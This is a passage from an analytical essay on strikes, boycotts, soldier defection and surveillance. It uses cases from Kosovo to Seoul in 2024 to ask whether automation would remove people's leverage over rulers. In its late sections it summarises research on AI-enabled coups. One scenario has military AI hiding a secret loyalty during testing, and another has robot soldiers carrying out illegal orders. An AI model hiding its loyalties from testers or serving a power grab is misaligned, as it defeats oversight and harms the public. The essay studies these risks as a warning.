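The occupiers of the Ruhr had wanted its coal, but Slobodan Milošević, who took control of Serbia in the late 1980s, wanted Kosovo itself. About 90% of the province's 2 million people were Albanian, but many Serbs regarded it as the cradle of their civilization. Milošević had risen to power by promising to take it back from the Albanians.

Albanian miners in Kosovo tried a strike first, staying underground for six days in February 1989 to defend the province's autonomy. To end the strike, the provincial leaders whom Milošević had appointed resigned. He rejected the resignations, had emergency powers imposed and arrested the suspected ringleaders. More strikes followed, and the authorities broke them by sending every striker a letter threatening arrest or dismissal. Clark (2009), a peace activist who had worked with the Kosovo movement, concludes in *The limits of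 prudence* that Milošević did not need Albanian labor and was prepared to let production in Kosovo collapse.

He then dismissed the workers himself. The chronology in Clark's *Civil Resistance in Kosovo* (2000) dates the first dismissals of Albanian police officers to April 1990 and sackings at the medical faculty to August. Estimates in openDemocracy's *Nonviolent struggle in Kosovo* put the total at 120,000 to 140,000 workers. More than 80% of employed Albanians eventually lost their jobs.

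After that, Albanians had no labor left to withhold from the state. They could still refuse to recognize it, so they boycotted Serbian elections and declared independence. The boycott may have helped Milošević. Albanian voters could have made the Serbian presidential election of December 1992 much closer, but by staying home they gave up one of the few kinds of influence they still had.

Serbs took over some of the Albanians' posts, and the government offered others incentives to settle in the province, but much of the work stopped. No reliable figure exists for what this cost Serbia, but Kosovo's mines, chemical factories and power plants had contributed significantly to the Yugoslav economy. Milošević accepted the loss because, in the terms of the invented country, holding Kosovo was worth more to him than everything the strikers could take away.

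Meanwhile, the Albanians organized a society that could manage without Serbia. At its peak, their parallel school system had more than 20,000 teachers and 350,000 pupils and students, many of whom studied outside the buildings the authorities had closed to them. Its organizers raised money through voluntary taxes on families and businesses in Kosovo and abroad. A parallel medical network ran 90 clinics. These institutions kept Albanians in Kosovo when the government wanted them to leave, but they put little pressure on Belgrade.

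Ibrahim Rugova, who led the movement, hoped that foreign governments would supply the pressure. Those governments praised the movement's restraint but refused to support independence. When diplomats negotiated an end to the war in neighbouring Bosnia in November 1995, they left Kosovo out. A more disruptive approach got more attention. When university students planned a march in autumn 1997, diplomats from twelve countries came to ask them to postpone it. On 1 October, 15,000 students marched anyway, and pictures of police beating them spread around the world.

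By then an armed group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, had begun attacking police and alleged collaborators. Serbian forces massacred villagers in the Drenica region in early 1998, and thousands of men joined the guerrillas. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days until Serbia withdrew, so the chain of intermediaries did eventually influence Belgrade, but through military force. Clark argues that civil resistance had helped by postponing war when it would have been most dangerous and by winning sympathy abroad. But many Kosovo Albanians concluded that armed struggle had succeeded where civil resistance had failed.

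Milošević's fall is the best comparison with the miners' strike of 1989. On 29 September 2000, days after he lost an election and refused to accept the result, several thousand miners went on strike at Kolubara, in Serbia proper. Their coal fuelled about half of Serbia's electricity. In early October, police sent to clear the mine gave way when crowds arrived to support the strikers, and he fell from power on 5 October. The strike was not the only cause, since he had already lost a war and an election. But it threatened Belgrade's electricity supply, so he could not ignore it as he had ignored the 1989 strike, which took place in a province whose output he was willing to lose.

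### Oil workers in Venezuela and Iran

A state funded by oil depends heavily on the work of very few of its citizens. Strikes at national oil companies have therefore been among the most dangerous any government has faced, though their results have varied widely.

On 2 December 2002, Venezuela's main business federation and its largest union confederation called a general strike to force President Hugo Chávez to resign or hold early elections. Managers and staff of the state oil company, PDVSA, joined the strike, withholding the country's main export. Oil output fell from around 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million, tanker captains anchored their ships, and the country ran short of petrol.

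Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of PDVSA's roughly 40,000 employees. Loyal workers, retired staff, soldiers and contractors replaced them, new crews moved the tankers, and Brazil sent petrol. The replacement workforce lacked many of the company's most experienced engineers, but it only had to restore enough output to bring in some money before the strikers gave up.

The strike badly damaged Venezuela's economy. GDP was about 25% lower in the first quarter of 2003 than a year earlier, and outside estimates suggest that oil output never fully recovered. But much of the loss fell on the private businesses that had closed in support of the strike, and by February they were reopening. The strike petered out with Chávez still in office, and in August 2004 he won a recall referendum with about 59% of the vote.

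PDVSA's managers had leverage because they ran the company with a good deal of independence. When they lost the strike, Chávez gained control of the company. He could then fill its posts with supporters and spend its income as he liked, so a second oil strike would have been much harder to organize.

Iran's oil workers did better in 1978. When they began striking that autumn, the country was producing nearly 6 million barrels a day. In November the Shah appointed a military government, and threats and arrests pushed many strikers back to work. They walked out again in December and had stopped all exports by the end of the month. Foreign technicians were leaving the country, and the army could not run the oilfields. At the request of the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, the strikers later agreed to pump enough oil for Iranians' own use, which kept the public on their side. The Shah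 left in January 1979.

Part of the difference is that Chávez found substitutes for his oil workers and the Shah did not. Chávez also had millions of supporters, many of whom saw the strike as an attempt by the rich to finish what a failed coup had started that April. A ruler's ability to replace strikers depends on how many people are willing to work for him, as well as on how many know how to do the job. Chávez could find loyal workers inside PDVSA because the company was as divided as the country. Hardly anyone was willing to break a strike for the Shah, whose civil servants, bank staff and electricity workers were also striking.

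### Bahrain, 2011

Bahrain is the closest case to the problem of an entrenched rule. Under its 2002 constitution, an amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament and the king's approval. The king also appoints all 40 members of the upper chamber, so he can block an amendment either through them or by withholding his approval. In February 2011, crowds gathered at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama, to demand an elected government, and many soon wanted to end the monarchy. As a share of the population, the protests were among the largest on record.

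The protesters had much less labor to withhold than you would expect from their numbers. The 2010 census counted 1.23 million residents, and 54% of them were foreigners. Migrants, mostly from South Asia, held about three-quarters of the jobs. They could lose their right to stay if they lost their jobs, and they had little to gain from an elected government because they would have no vote.

Even the state's income was largely beyond the protesters' reach. Oil and gas supplied more than four-fifths of government revenue, and most of Bahrain's crude came from Abu Safah, an offshore field shared with Saudi Arabia and run by the Saudi state oil company, Saudi Aramco. If every Bahraini oil worker had gone on strike, Aramco's staff would have kept most of the crude flowing.

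In mid-March, the country's trade union federation called a general strike, which lasted until 22 March. It disrupted schools, the refinery and the aluminium smelter. The education ministry replaced striking teachers with volunteers, and public and private employers dismissed more than 4,000 people.

The king's security forces were also partly foreign. Most of the protesters came from Bahrain's Shia majority. For years, the Sunni monarchy had kept most Shia out of the forces and recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Yemen, Syria and Jordan. Few of these recruits had relatives in the crowd. On 14 March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates crossed into Bahrain. They mainly guarded important sites, which left Bahrain's own forces free to clear the roundabout two days later.

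None of this cost the king much money, and he may even have come out ahead, because neighbouring monarchies promised Bahrain $10 billion in aid over ten years. But he had less political independence, because he now relied more heavily on Saudi Arabia, whose rulers did not want an elected government next door.

The protesters looked for intermediaries too. American unions lodged a complaint under the United States' free trade agreement with Bahrain, and worker delegates lodged another at the International Labour Organization. Bahrain's government agreed in 2012 to reinstate the dismissed workers, and most of them got their jobs back. But the American government also needed the king to keep hosting the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, which has its headquarters in Bahrain. It was willing to press him to rehire strikers, but not to risk the base to make him give up his veto. The appointed chamber is still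 there, and in 2016 a court dissolved the largest opposition party.

### Does oil income protect autocrats?

Bahrain is a rentier state, meaning it is funded mainly by resource income or other outside revenue rather than taxes on its citizens' work. Rentier states are the closest existing parallel to an economy that runs without its people's labor. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Political scientists have long made the same argument about oil revenue, and have tested it.

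Michael Ross's article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. Ross suggested three reasons. An oil-rich government can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. It can also afford a bigger security apparatus. And oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs where workers elsewhere have learned to organize.

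Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo rejected this conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that Saudi Arabia may differ from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and that its monarchy might have survived without oil. So they tracked individual countries over very long periods, some from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became more autocratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

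Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries, so oil did little for local rulers. Governments then nationalized their oil industries and began collecting the profit themselves. When Andersen and Ross looked separately at the period since about 1980, they found that oil-rich autocracies had become less likely than others to turn democratic, a change hidden by averaging over two centuries.

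Haber and Menaldo were right that the earlier comparisons couldn't show causation, and the reply to them depends on where one divides the period. But dividing it in the 1970s makes sense, because a ruler can only use income he controls. Oil has probably helped autocrats stay in power since then, though nobody has measured well by how much. Control of income would also matter in an automated economy. Machines that belong to many competing owners, or that an elected government can tax, would not free a veto holder from relying on other people the way his own machines would.

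Oil rulers also act as though they still fear their citizens. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He would be unlikely to have done so if his subjects had no leverage. They may not have been able to stop the flow of oil for long, but they could have protested in large numbers and forced his soldiers to choose between him and the protesters.

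### Why these cases understate the problem

In each of these cases, rulers replaced the people resisting them with other people. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, which gave those people some influence and meant that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

A ruler who replaces strikers therefore comes to depend on their replacements. This is usually better for him, since he can choose people who have fewer ties to the resisters or more to lose, but he still has to keep them content. French railwaymen wanted extra pay and double seniority. Chávez needed people inside PDVSA who believed in him. Milošević could do without Albanian miners but needed Serbian soldiers to hold Kosovo. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing, hundreds of Serbian reservists abandoned their posts there and went home to towns where their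 parents had been demonstrating for their return.

A ruler with oil income still depends on human labor, but he can buy it from people in other countries, who make his cars, grow his wheat and repair his refineries. He also needs buyers for the oil, and foreign governments can refuse to buy it. Britain organized a boycott of Iranian oil in 1951, and the loss of revenue weakened the Iranian government before a coup overthrew it two years later.

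With full automation, rulers would need neither the people resisting them nor human replacements. The occupiers of the Ruhr ran the trains with a tenth of the staff and got about a third of the coal. Machines that could do all the railwaymen's work would have delivered all the coal, with no risk of a second strike. At Vorkuta, the authorities had to find guards who couldn't understand the prisoners; if machines had been the guards, the prisoners would have had nobody to win over.

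## Would machine enforcement remove the last human refusal?

A ruler who no longer needs people's labor may still need people to make arrests. If machines have made strikes harmless, soldiers who won't fire on a crowd and police who won't clear a square may be the last people whose refusal can hurt the ruler. Judging how much they could still achieve requires knowing how often such refusals have decided the outcome of an uprising and how much of their work machines can do.

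### How much depends on the soldiers?

In Stephan and Chenoweth's analysis of 94 nonviolent campaigns, large-scale defections by security forces multiplied the odds of success, compared with failure, by about 46. Ignoring partial successes, a campaign with a 20% chance of winning without defections would have a better than 90% chance with them.

An effect this large, estimated from so few cases, is unlikely to be precise. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, cites a much smaller figure from Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, that defections make a mass uprising 60% more likely to succeed. That would raise the same campaign's chances from 20% to only 32%. The 2008 data also don't show whether soldiers changed sides before or after a campaign started winning, so Stephan and Chenoweth did not claim to have shown that defections cause success. Soldiers who can see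 that a ruler is about to fall have good reason to abandon him, and by then their defection may add little.

Major defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians or officials shifted their loyalty when the security forces did not. Soldiers may still have mattered in those cases, because a ruler who doubts that his troops will obey may resign without testing them, and the data will then show no defection. *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), which surveyed forty confrontations between dictators and protesters from 1946 to 2014, describes the military as "the ultimate arbiter of regime survival".

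Most soldiers who refuse orders do not change sides. In *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (2016), the sociologist Sharon Nepstad describes a range of responses, from loyalty through shirking, selective compliance, desertion and outright disobedience to mutiny. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make responses such as shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent campaigns. This may explain why Stephan and Chenoweth, who counted only large, systematic breakdowns in obedience, found no significant link between nonviolent methods and defection.

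### Why soldiers refuse

In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, Nepstad (2013) compared three countries where mass protests began in 2011. The army sided with the protesters in Egypt, stayed loyal in Bahrain and split in Syria. She attributes the difference mainly to whether troops benefited from the regime and whether they expected it to survive.

Benefits can give an army a reason to desert a ruler as well as to defend him. Hosni Mubarak had made Egypt's generals rich, but his son Gamal threatened the army's financial interests, and deserting the family was a way to protect those interests. In Syria, Alawites were 11% of the population and more than 90% of security chiefs and military officers, so most commanders had a stake in the Alawite-dominated state. Many ordinary soldiers came from the Sunni majority and had orders to shoot at Sunni crowds. Nepstad argues that shared ties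 of this kind can outweigh the fear of punishment for disobeying. Bahrain's partly foreign forces had few such ties to the protesters.

Even soldiers who gain nothing from a ruler are unlikely to desert him if they think he will win. They judge this partly by what other countries do, so the arrival of friendly foreign troops can keep a ruler's army loyal. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* describes research by Jean-Baptiste Gallopin that puts more weight on soldiers' guesses about one another. Soldiers want to survive and to avoid bloodshed within their own ranks, so a few people who act decisively can change what the others expect and start either a wave of defections or a crackdown.

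Soldiers may fear punishment from their commanders if they refuse orders and from the next government if they obey. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center found that low-ranking soldiers are most likely to obey when their commanders can monitor and punish them. A trial under the next government is a more distant threat, but it seems closer as the ruler's position weakens. Officers who have already killed people, however, may prefer to keep the ruler in power because they can expect a trial if he falls.

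In 2019, mass protests known as the Hirak broke out against Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika. The army abandoned him, and although the protests continued for another year, it never sent troops to fire on them. During the uprising, Grewal used Facebook advertisements to recruit 2,235 people for a survey, all of whom said they were serving or former military personnel. Their answers suggested that the army held back because the protesters were peaceful and friendly to soldiers, and because repression in the 1990s had led to a civil war that killed more than 200,000 people.

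The sample may not represent the army, and soldiers may describe their motives too favorably. But Grewal also ran an experiment within the survey. When he reminded respondents that protesters were calling for civilian control of the military, they became more willing to repress the protesters. Reminders that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, supported the regime had the same effect. The first result is bad news for anyone trying to remove a veto held by the army itself, as in Myanmar, because the demand threatens the people whose restraint the protesters need.

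### Are conscripts safer to face?

If soldiers refuse because they have ties to the crowd, conscript armies should refuse more often than professional ones. Conscripts come from the same families and neighbourhoods as the protesters and go home after a year or two.

Activists seem to believe this. In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* (2022), Cebul and Grewal reminded some Algerians during the Hirak that conscripts made up much of their army. Those who were reminded expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. Across countries from 1945 to 2013, conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year. It was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success.

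Johnson and Margulies (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, studied individual days of protest instead of whole campaigns. For more than 36,000 protest days in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, they recorded whether soldiers appeared and what they did. They found no evidence that conscript armies were less violent, and governments with conscripts were more likely to send soldiers against protesters.

The two findings can both be true. People may turn out in larger numbers because they trust conscripts, and the size of the crowd may then have the effect credited to the conscripts' sympathy. The daily data also include many small protests that did little to test soldiers' loyalty. Still, Johnson and Margulies measured soldiers' behaviour more directly, so soldiers' ties to the crowd probably protect protesters less than activists hope. Professional soldiers have also refused orders, as some did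 in South Korea.

### Seoul, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. A military decree soon banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so the Assembly could end it if 151 of its 300 members met and voted before soldiers stopped them.

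Helicopters carrying special forces landed at the Assembly shortly before midnight. They were late because an officer in the command that controls Seoul's airspace had repeatedly withheld clearance when nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Police at the gates let some members through and turned others away, and several climbed the fence. Thousands of people gathered outside and argued with the troops. Soldiers broke windows to enter the building, where Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers.

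The soldiers had enough weapons to force their way into the chamber, but they didn't. Just after one in the morning, the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not done so. A colonel from another command, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove members. When the Constitutional Court dismissed him in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

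Almost all of this was shirking, which is at the mild end of Nepstad's range, and no unit changed sides. An airspace controller asked for a reason, some soldiers moved slowly, and a colonel stopped his men at a bridge. But these small delays mattered a great deal because the vote took place little more than an hour after the helicopters landed.

The special forces were mostly professionals, so conscription doesn't explain their restraint. The risk of later punishment may explain part of it. In 1996, a court convicted two former presidents, both generals, for a 1979 coup and the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. The troops also had reason to doubt that Yoon would last, since even his own party's leader had opposed the declaration. And like the German officials who defied Kapp in 1920, they could point to a lawful authority that disagreed with the man giving the orders.

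Yoon's guards were at first more obedient. On 3 January 2025, the presidential security service blocked investigators who came to arrest him, and the investigators left after more than five hours. When they returned on 15 January with a much larger police force, most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators arrested him.

### What would change with machines?

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, predicted that autocrats would find them "perfect tools of repression". It argued that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, but a leader with robots would not have to fear rebellion. This fits the evidence that soldiers refuse for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as having relatives in the crowd, depending on the next government for a pension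 or fearing trial.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government can't antagonize them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let somebody else do so. They can also use their discretion, as an organization or as individuals. Automation would weaken both restraints and make the forces more capable.

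Machine enforcement would also remove the last human refusal long before machines had taken every job. Suppose the council in the invented country has 1,000 police officers and needs 600 to clear a large crowd from the square. If 401 officers refuse, only 599 are left and the crowd is safe. The table shows what happens if machines take over some of the officers' jobs and always obey.

| Jobs done by machines | Officers left | Officers still needed | Refusals that would save the crowd |
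|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 401 (40% of officers) |
| 300 | 700 | 300 | 401 (57%) |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 401 (80%) |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | No number is enough |

The crowd still needs 401 officers to refuse, but the force is shrinking. At 60% automation, the machines would still clear the square even if every remaining officer refused. The council also chooses whom to dismiss, and if it starts with the officers it trusts least, the crowd's chances fall faster than the percentages alone indicate.

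Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to seizures of power. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup might then have no effect, and the new ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped him. He would no longer need La Boétie's chain of people who profit from a tyranny.

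Militaries could end up with such a force without setting out to build one. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power pushes officials to buy robot soldiers quickly. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear priority when the two conflict, so in some cases they carry out illegal orders. The force also needn't include the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

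Whoever develops a military's AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide during testing and act on once the military was using it. This could hurt a ruler as much as help him. An automated guard would not remove the danger that La Boétie saw in the Roman emperors' archers, since engineers who could alter its software would pose the same danger. But there would be few of them, and they would have no particular reason to side with the crowd. If AI did the engineering as well, even they might lose their power over the ruler.

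Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines don't panic or take revenge. Human Rights Watch accepts that this has some merit. Frightened soldiers have fired into many crowds, and a machine that doesn't need to protect itself could wait much longer before using force. It might clear a square without killing anyone. That would be better for the people in the square, but it would also give the rest of the public less reason to be angry.

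### Can outrage replace the soldier's refusal?

Brian Martin, the sympathetic critic of Sharp, thinks activists worry too much about robot police. In *Killer robots and deepfakes* (2023), he points out that human police already carry guns and sometimes massacre protesters. In 1960, South African police killed perhaps a hundred people at Sharpeville, shooting many of them in the back. The police tried to hide the killings, but journalists were there and the news spread worldwide. If robots did the same, Martin argues, people would blame the officials who had sent them, and getting credible accounts out would again matter most. He treats protest mainly as a message to observers, who would still be human.

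He is probably right that people would be outraged. Human Rights Watch cites a survey in which more than half the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life in war. The survey was small and informal, but nothing suggests that the public would forgive a government more easily because it had used machines.

In Sharp's theory, however, outrage hurts a ruler only if the people who feel it can withdraw something he needs. After Sharpeville, investors took money out of South Africa and foreign governments condemned the killings. The South African government banned the two main African opposition movements within weeks, and white minority rule lasted another 34 years. It became much harder to sustain in the 1980s, when black workers had built strong unions through which they could withhold their labor, townships were in revolt and foreign banks refused to renew loans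 to the country.

Suppose robots carry out a future Sharpeville for a ruler whose economy is also automated. He has no soldiers who could see the pictures and refuse to serve. Workers can strike, but production continues. Citizens may stop believing in his right to rule, but that does him little harm if he needs nothing from them. The only people who could still put pressure on him are those abroad and anyone at home who supplies something he can't replace. If he buys his chips from another country, for instance, its government could stop selling them. Martin's argument therefore holds as long as some observers have leverage, and automation is likely to take it from the ruler's own citizens first.

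Robots would also remove what has often been the most important audience for a shooting, the people carrying it out. They know what happened without a journalist telling them. Without them, everything would depend on pictures reaching people farther away, and Martin himself warns in the same article that AI-generated videos may lead the public to dismiss real ones as fake.

He adds that weapons have no obvious use against strikes and boycotts. This is true because, as Sharp pointed out, shooting a miner doesn't get coal dug, but it is reassuring only if the ruler still wants the miner to dig.

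Martin suggests that protesters might try to win the robots over, but whether an AI enforcer would refuse an order would depend mostly on how its developers had trained it and very little on the crowd.

### Stopping a crowd before it forms

All of this assumes that a crowd can gather. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it could put any pressure on the government. Such a state wouldn't need to find out whether its police would shoot protesters.

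The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why a small intervention can have such a large effect. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. For example, a town might have 100 people who all want to protest but differ in how safe they need to feel first.

| Number of people | Others who must be out before each joins | Size of crowd once they join |
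|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 |

Two people go out regardless of what anyone else does. Three others see them and follow, that brings out the next five, and so on until the whole town is in the street.

Now suppose the police detain one of the first two that morning. The other goes out alone. The three people who were waiting for two stay at home, so the next five do too, and nobody else joins. If the police had detained one of the last 60 instead, 99 people would have protested. One arrest can therefore prevent almost the whole protest if the police know whom to arrest.

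This town is unusually fragile, because each group is just large enough to bring out the next. If four people were willing to go first instead of two, the police would have to detain three of them. Arrests can also make people angry enough to join sooner. But a government that can identify the likely first movers still has a much easier job than one that has to face the whole town.

Surveillance can prevent protests without any arrests. If cameras make protest riskier, and everyone in the original town now needs to see one more person in the street than they used to before joining, the first two people wait for somebody else and nobody goes out. An outside observer could easily mistake this for contentment. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, which could frighten people away from protests simply because a government might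 use them.

The same reasoning applies to defection, if Gallopin is right that it spreads from a few decisive people. A commander who used software to read his soldiers' messages could find the likely first refusers and send them elsewhere. Monitoring and the threat of punishment already make soldiers more obedient, so AI could increase obedience long before it replaced human soldiers.

### Does surveillance actually reduce protest?

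The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines records of government contracts for facial recognition with data on local unrest since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that had bought more had less unrest later.

A simple comparison could mislead, because a government might buy cameras just as unrest was dying down anyway. The four economists therefore used the weather, since people protest more in good weather and the weather has nothing to do with what the police have bought. Good weather produced less additional unrest in places that had more facial recognition, which is reasonably strong evidence that the technology suppressed protest. The result doesn't show how it did so, though the cameras may have helped police find organizers or frightened people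 into staying at home. The contracts came from a state that already had many police and few limits on using them, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrest of hundreds of protesters. At first the police mostly used it to find people who had already demonstrated. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they began using cameras in the Moscow metro to stop known activists on their way to possible protests. This is very close to detaining the first people who would protest.

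Newer language models can also search what people write to find organizers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help promote and debug a surveillance tool. The users said the tool searched social media for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China and passed reports to Chinese authorities. OpenAI couldn't confirm who had received the reports. With a tool like this, surveillance would no longer be limited by how many posts human analysts can read in a day.

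Surveillance has also failed to prevent mass protests. In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, crowds gathered in several Chinese cities to protest against Covid lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper. China had more cameras than any other country, but people across the country had lived under the same restrictions and became angry in the same few days, so the police could not have detained a few first movers in time. They later tracked down many participants, in some cases apparently through their phones. The government dropped most of its restrictions in December, but the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering, so the protests may have mattered less than the timing suggests.

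The people in these crowds shared a grievance and didn't need an organizer to bring them together. Noncooperation usually takes more planning. Strikers have to agree on a date, collect money and persuade one another that enough people will stay out, and they leave messages that can be read. Surveillance may therefore work well against a strike committee even if it works poorly against a sudden crowd.

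### Organizers use AI too

Organizers have used AI to inform people, protect those who speak out and expose their opponents. In June 2024, as huge protests spread through Kenya, a developer there made a chatbot that explained an unpopular tax bill. President William Ruto withdrew the bill the day after crowds broke into parliament. The chatbot probably contributed little, if anything, compared with anger over the taxes and police killings of protesters. In the months that followed, human rights groups accused the security forces of abducting dozens of government critics.

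After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, a group of journalists had two AI-generated presenters read the news so that no reporter had to show their face. This counters surveillance by protecting the first people to resist. In 2020, a Belarusian activist demonstrated software that he said could identify riot police behind their masks. Such a tool could make some officers hesitate for fear of later punishment. It didn't stop the repression, and Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, stayed in power.

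Cheap AI helps a small movement with translation, planning and publicity, but the government can use the same models and also has the phone records, the cameras and the power to arrest people. Unmasking the police would be pointless if the police were machines, because there would be nobody to identify.

### The people enforcement still needs

In late 2026, enforcement still needs many people. Machines can watch a street, match faces and follow a suspect from the air. Some can already select and attack targets. Human Rights Watch cites as examples missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and drones that circle an area until they find something to hit, although these have worked within narrow limits on place, time and type of target. But controlling a country also takes police to make arrests and search homes, guards to run prisons, and judges and clerks to process cases. Pilots and commanders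 still direct many armed drones, and technicians repair and rearm them.

Any of these people can refuse, but some refusals have more effect than others. A technician who leaves an armed drone unrepaired takes one machine out of use, while a commander who tells his troops to wait can keep a whole unit out of the square, much as Cho kept reinforcements on the far side of a bridge in Seoul. Their jobs will probably disappear at different rates, because software can take over watching screens and reading messages more easily than a robot can take a struggling person down a flight of stairs. Governments may therefore get very good at finding organizers while they still depend on human police to deal with crowds. Those police could still refuse, but fewer crowds might form if the government finds the organizers first.

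Armed forces are moving towards greater use of autonomous systems. The Pentagon, for example, is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. The command is meant for war, and the plan does not replace the soldiers or police who would face Americans at home. But a government that has already bought autonomous weapons for war has fewer obstacles to using them for other purposes.

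International rules are at an earlier stage. At least 129 countries support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's 2025 report. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia has resisted a binding text, and the United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement.

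Even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons might not protect protesters, because governments have held most of these talks under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which covers armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also applies to policing in peacetime. Without one, a government could use autonomous weapons against its own citizens without breaking the rules for their use in war.

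## What could people still withhold, and how long could they hold out?

Even if machines did all the work and policing, people would still buy things, pay taxes and rent, produce data, live on land and hold opinions about who has the right to rule. They could refuse any of these. A refusal would hurt a veto holder only if he still wanted what people were withholding and could not easily get it from someone else.

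Boycotts deserve the closest look, because people who have lost their jobs still have to shop.

### The South African boycotts

In early July 1985, about 150 women from the black townships of Port Elizabeth proposed a boycott of white-owned shops. They were angry about police brutality and conditions in the townships, and their group soon grew to 700. According to the South African History Archive's *Consumer Boycotts*, organizers spread the word mainly at mass meetings and at funerals, some of which drew 60,000 people.

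The black consumer boycott in South Africa began in mid-July, and observers reported that everyone complied, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. White shopkeepers had come to rely on black customers. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's black boycott takes hold* reported that black people's share of personal income had risen from 26% to 40% in a decade, and that their spending made up nearly half of the annual growth in the consumer goods market.

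By November, the shopkeepers were ready to bargain. The organizers suspended the boycott until March, and in return business owners arranged for the release of black leaders. The truce also suited the organizers, who feared that Christmas shopping would strain people's commitment.

Port Elizabeth's chamber of commerce went further, calling for an end to discriminatory laws and for black participation in central government. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's white-owned businesses feel bite of black boycotts* reported that after the boycott resumed in April 1986, twenty white business leaders formed a committee to demand that the government dismantle apartheid entirely. The journalist Allister Sparks, in *About-turn in South Africa as business feels the squeeze*, described a similar change across the country. He attributed it to general economic pressure, including a slump and the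 threat of foreign sanctions, so the boycotts were only one cause.

On 12 June 1986, the government imposed a new state of emergency, arrested thousands of people and drove the organizations behind the boycott underground. The boycott had won the release of some leaders and turned many businesspeople against apartheid, but it had not changed the constitution.

Some people also complied out of fear. The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africa blacks boycott white-owned stores to force change* (1985) mentions reports of people being forced to drink detergent, and mothers who were afraid to be seen buying baby food. *Workers and the Politics of Consumer Boycotts*, a 1986 article from a South African labour journal, argues that organizers need less coercion where they have more support. Organizers in Port Elizabeth seem to have needed relatively little.

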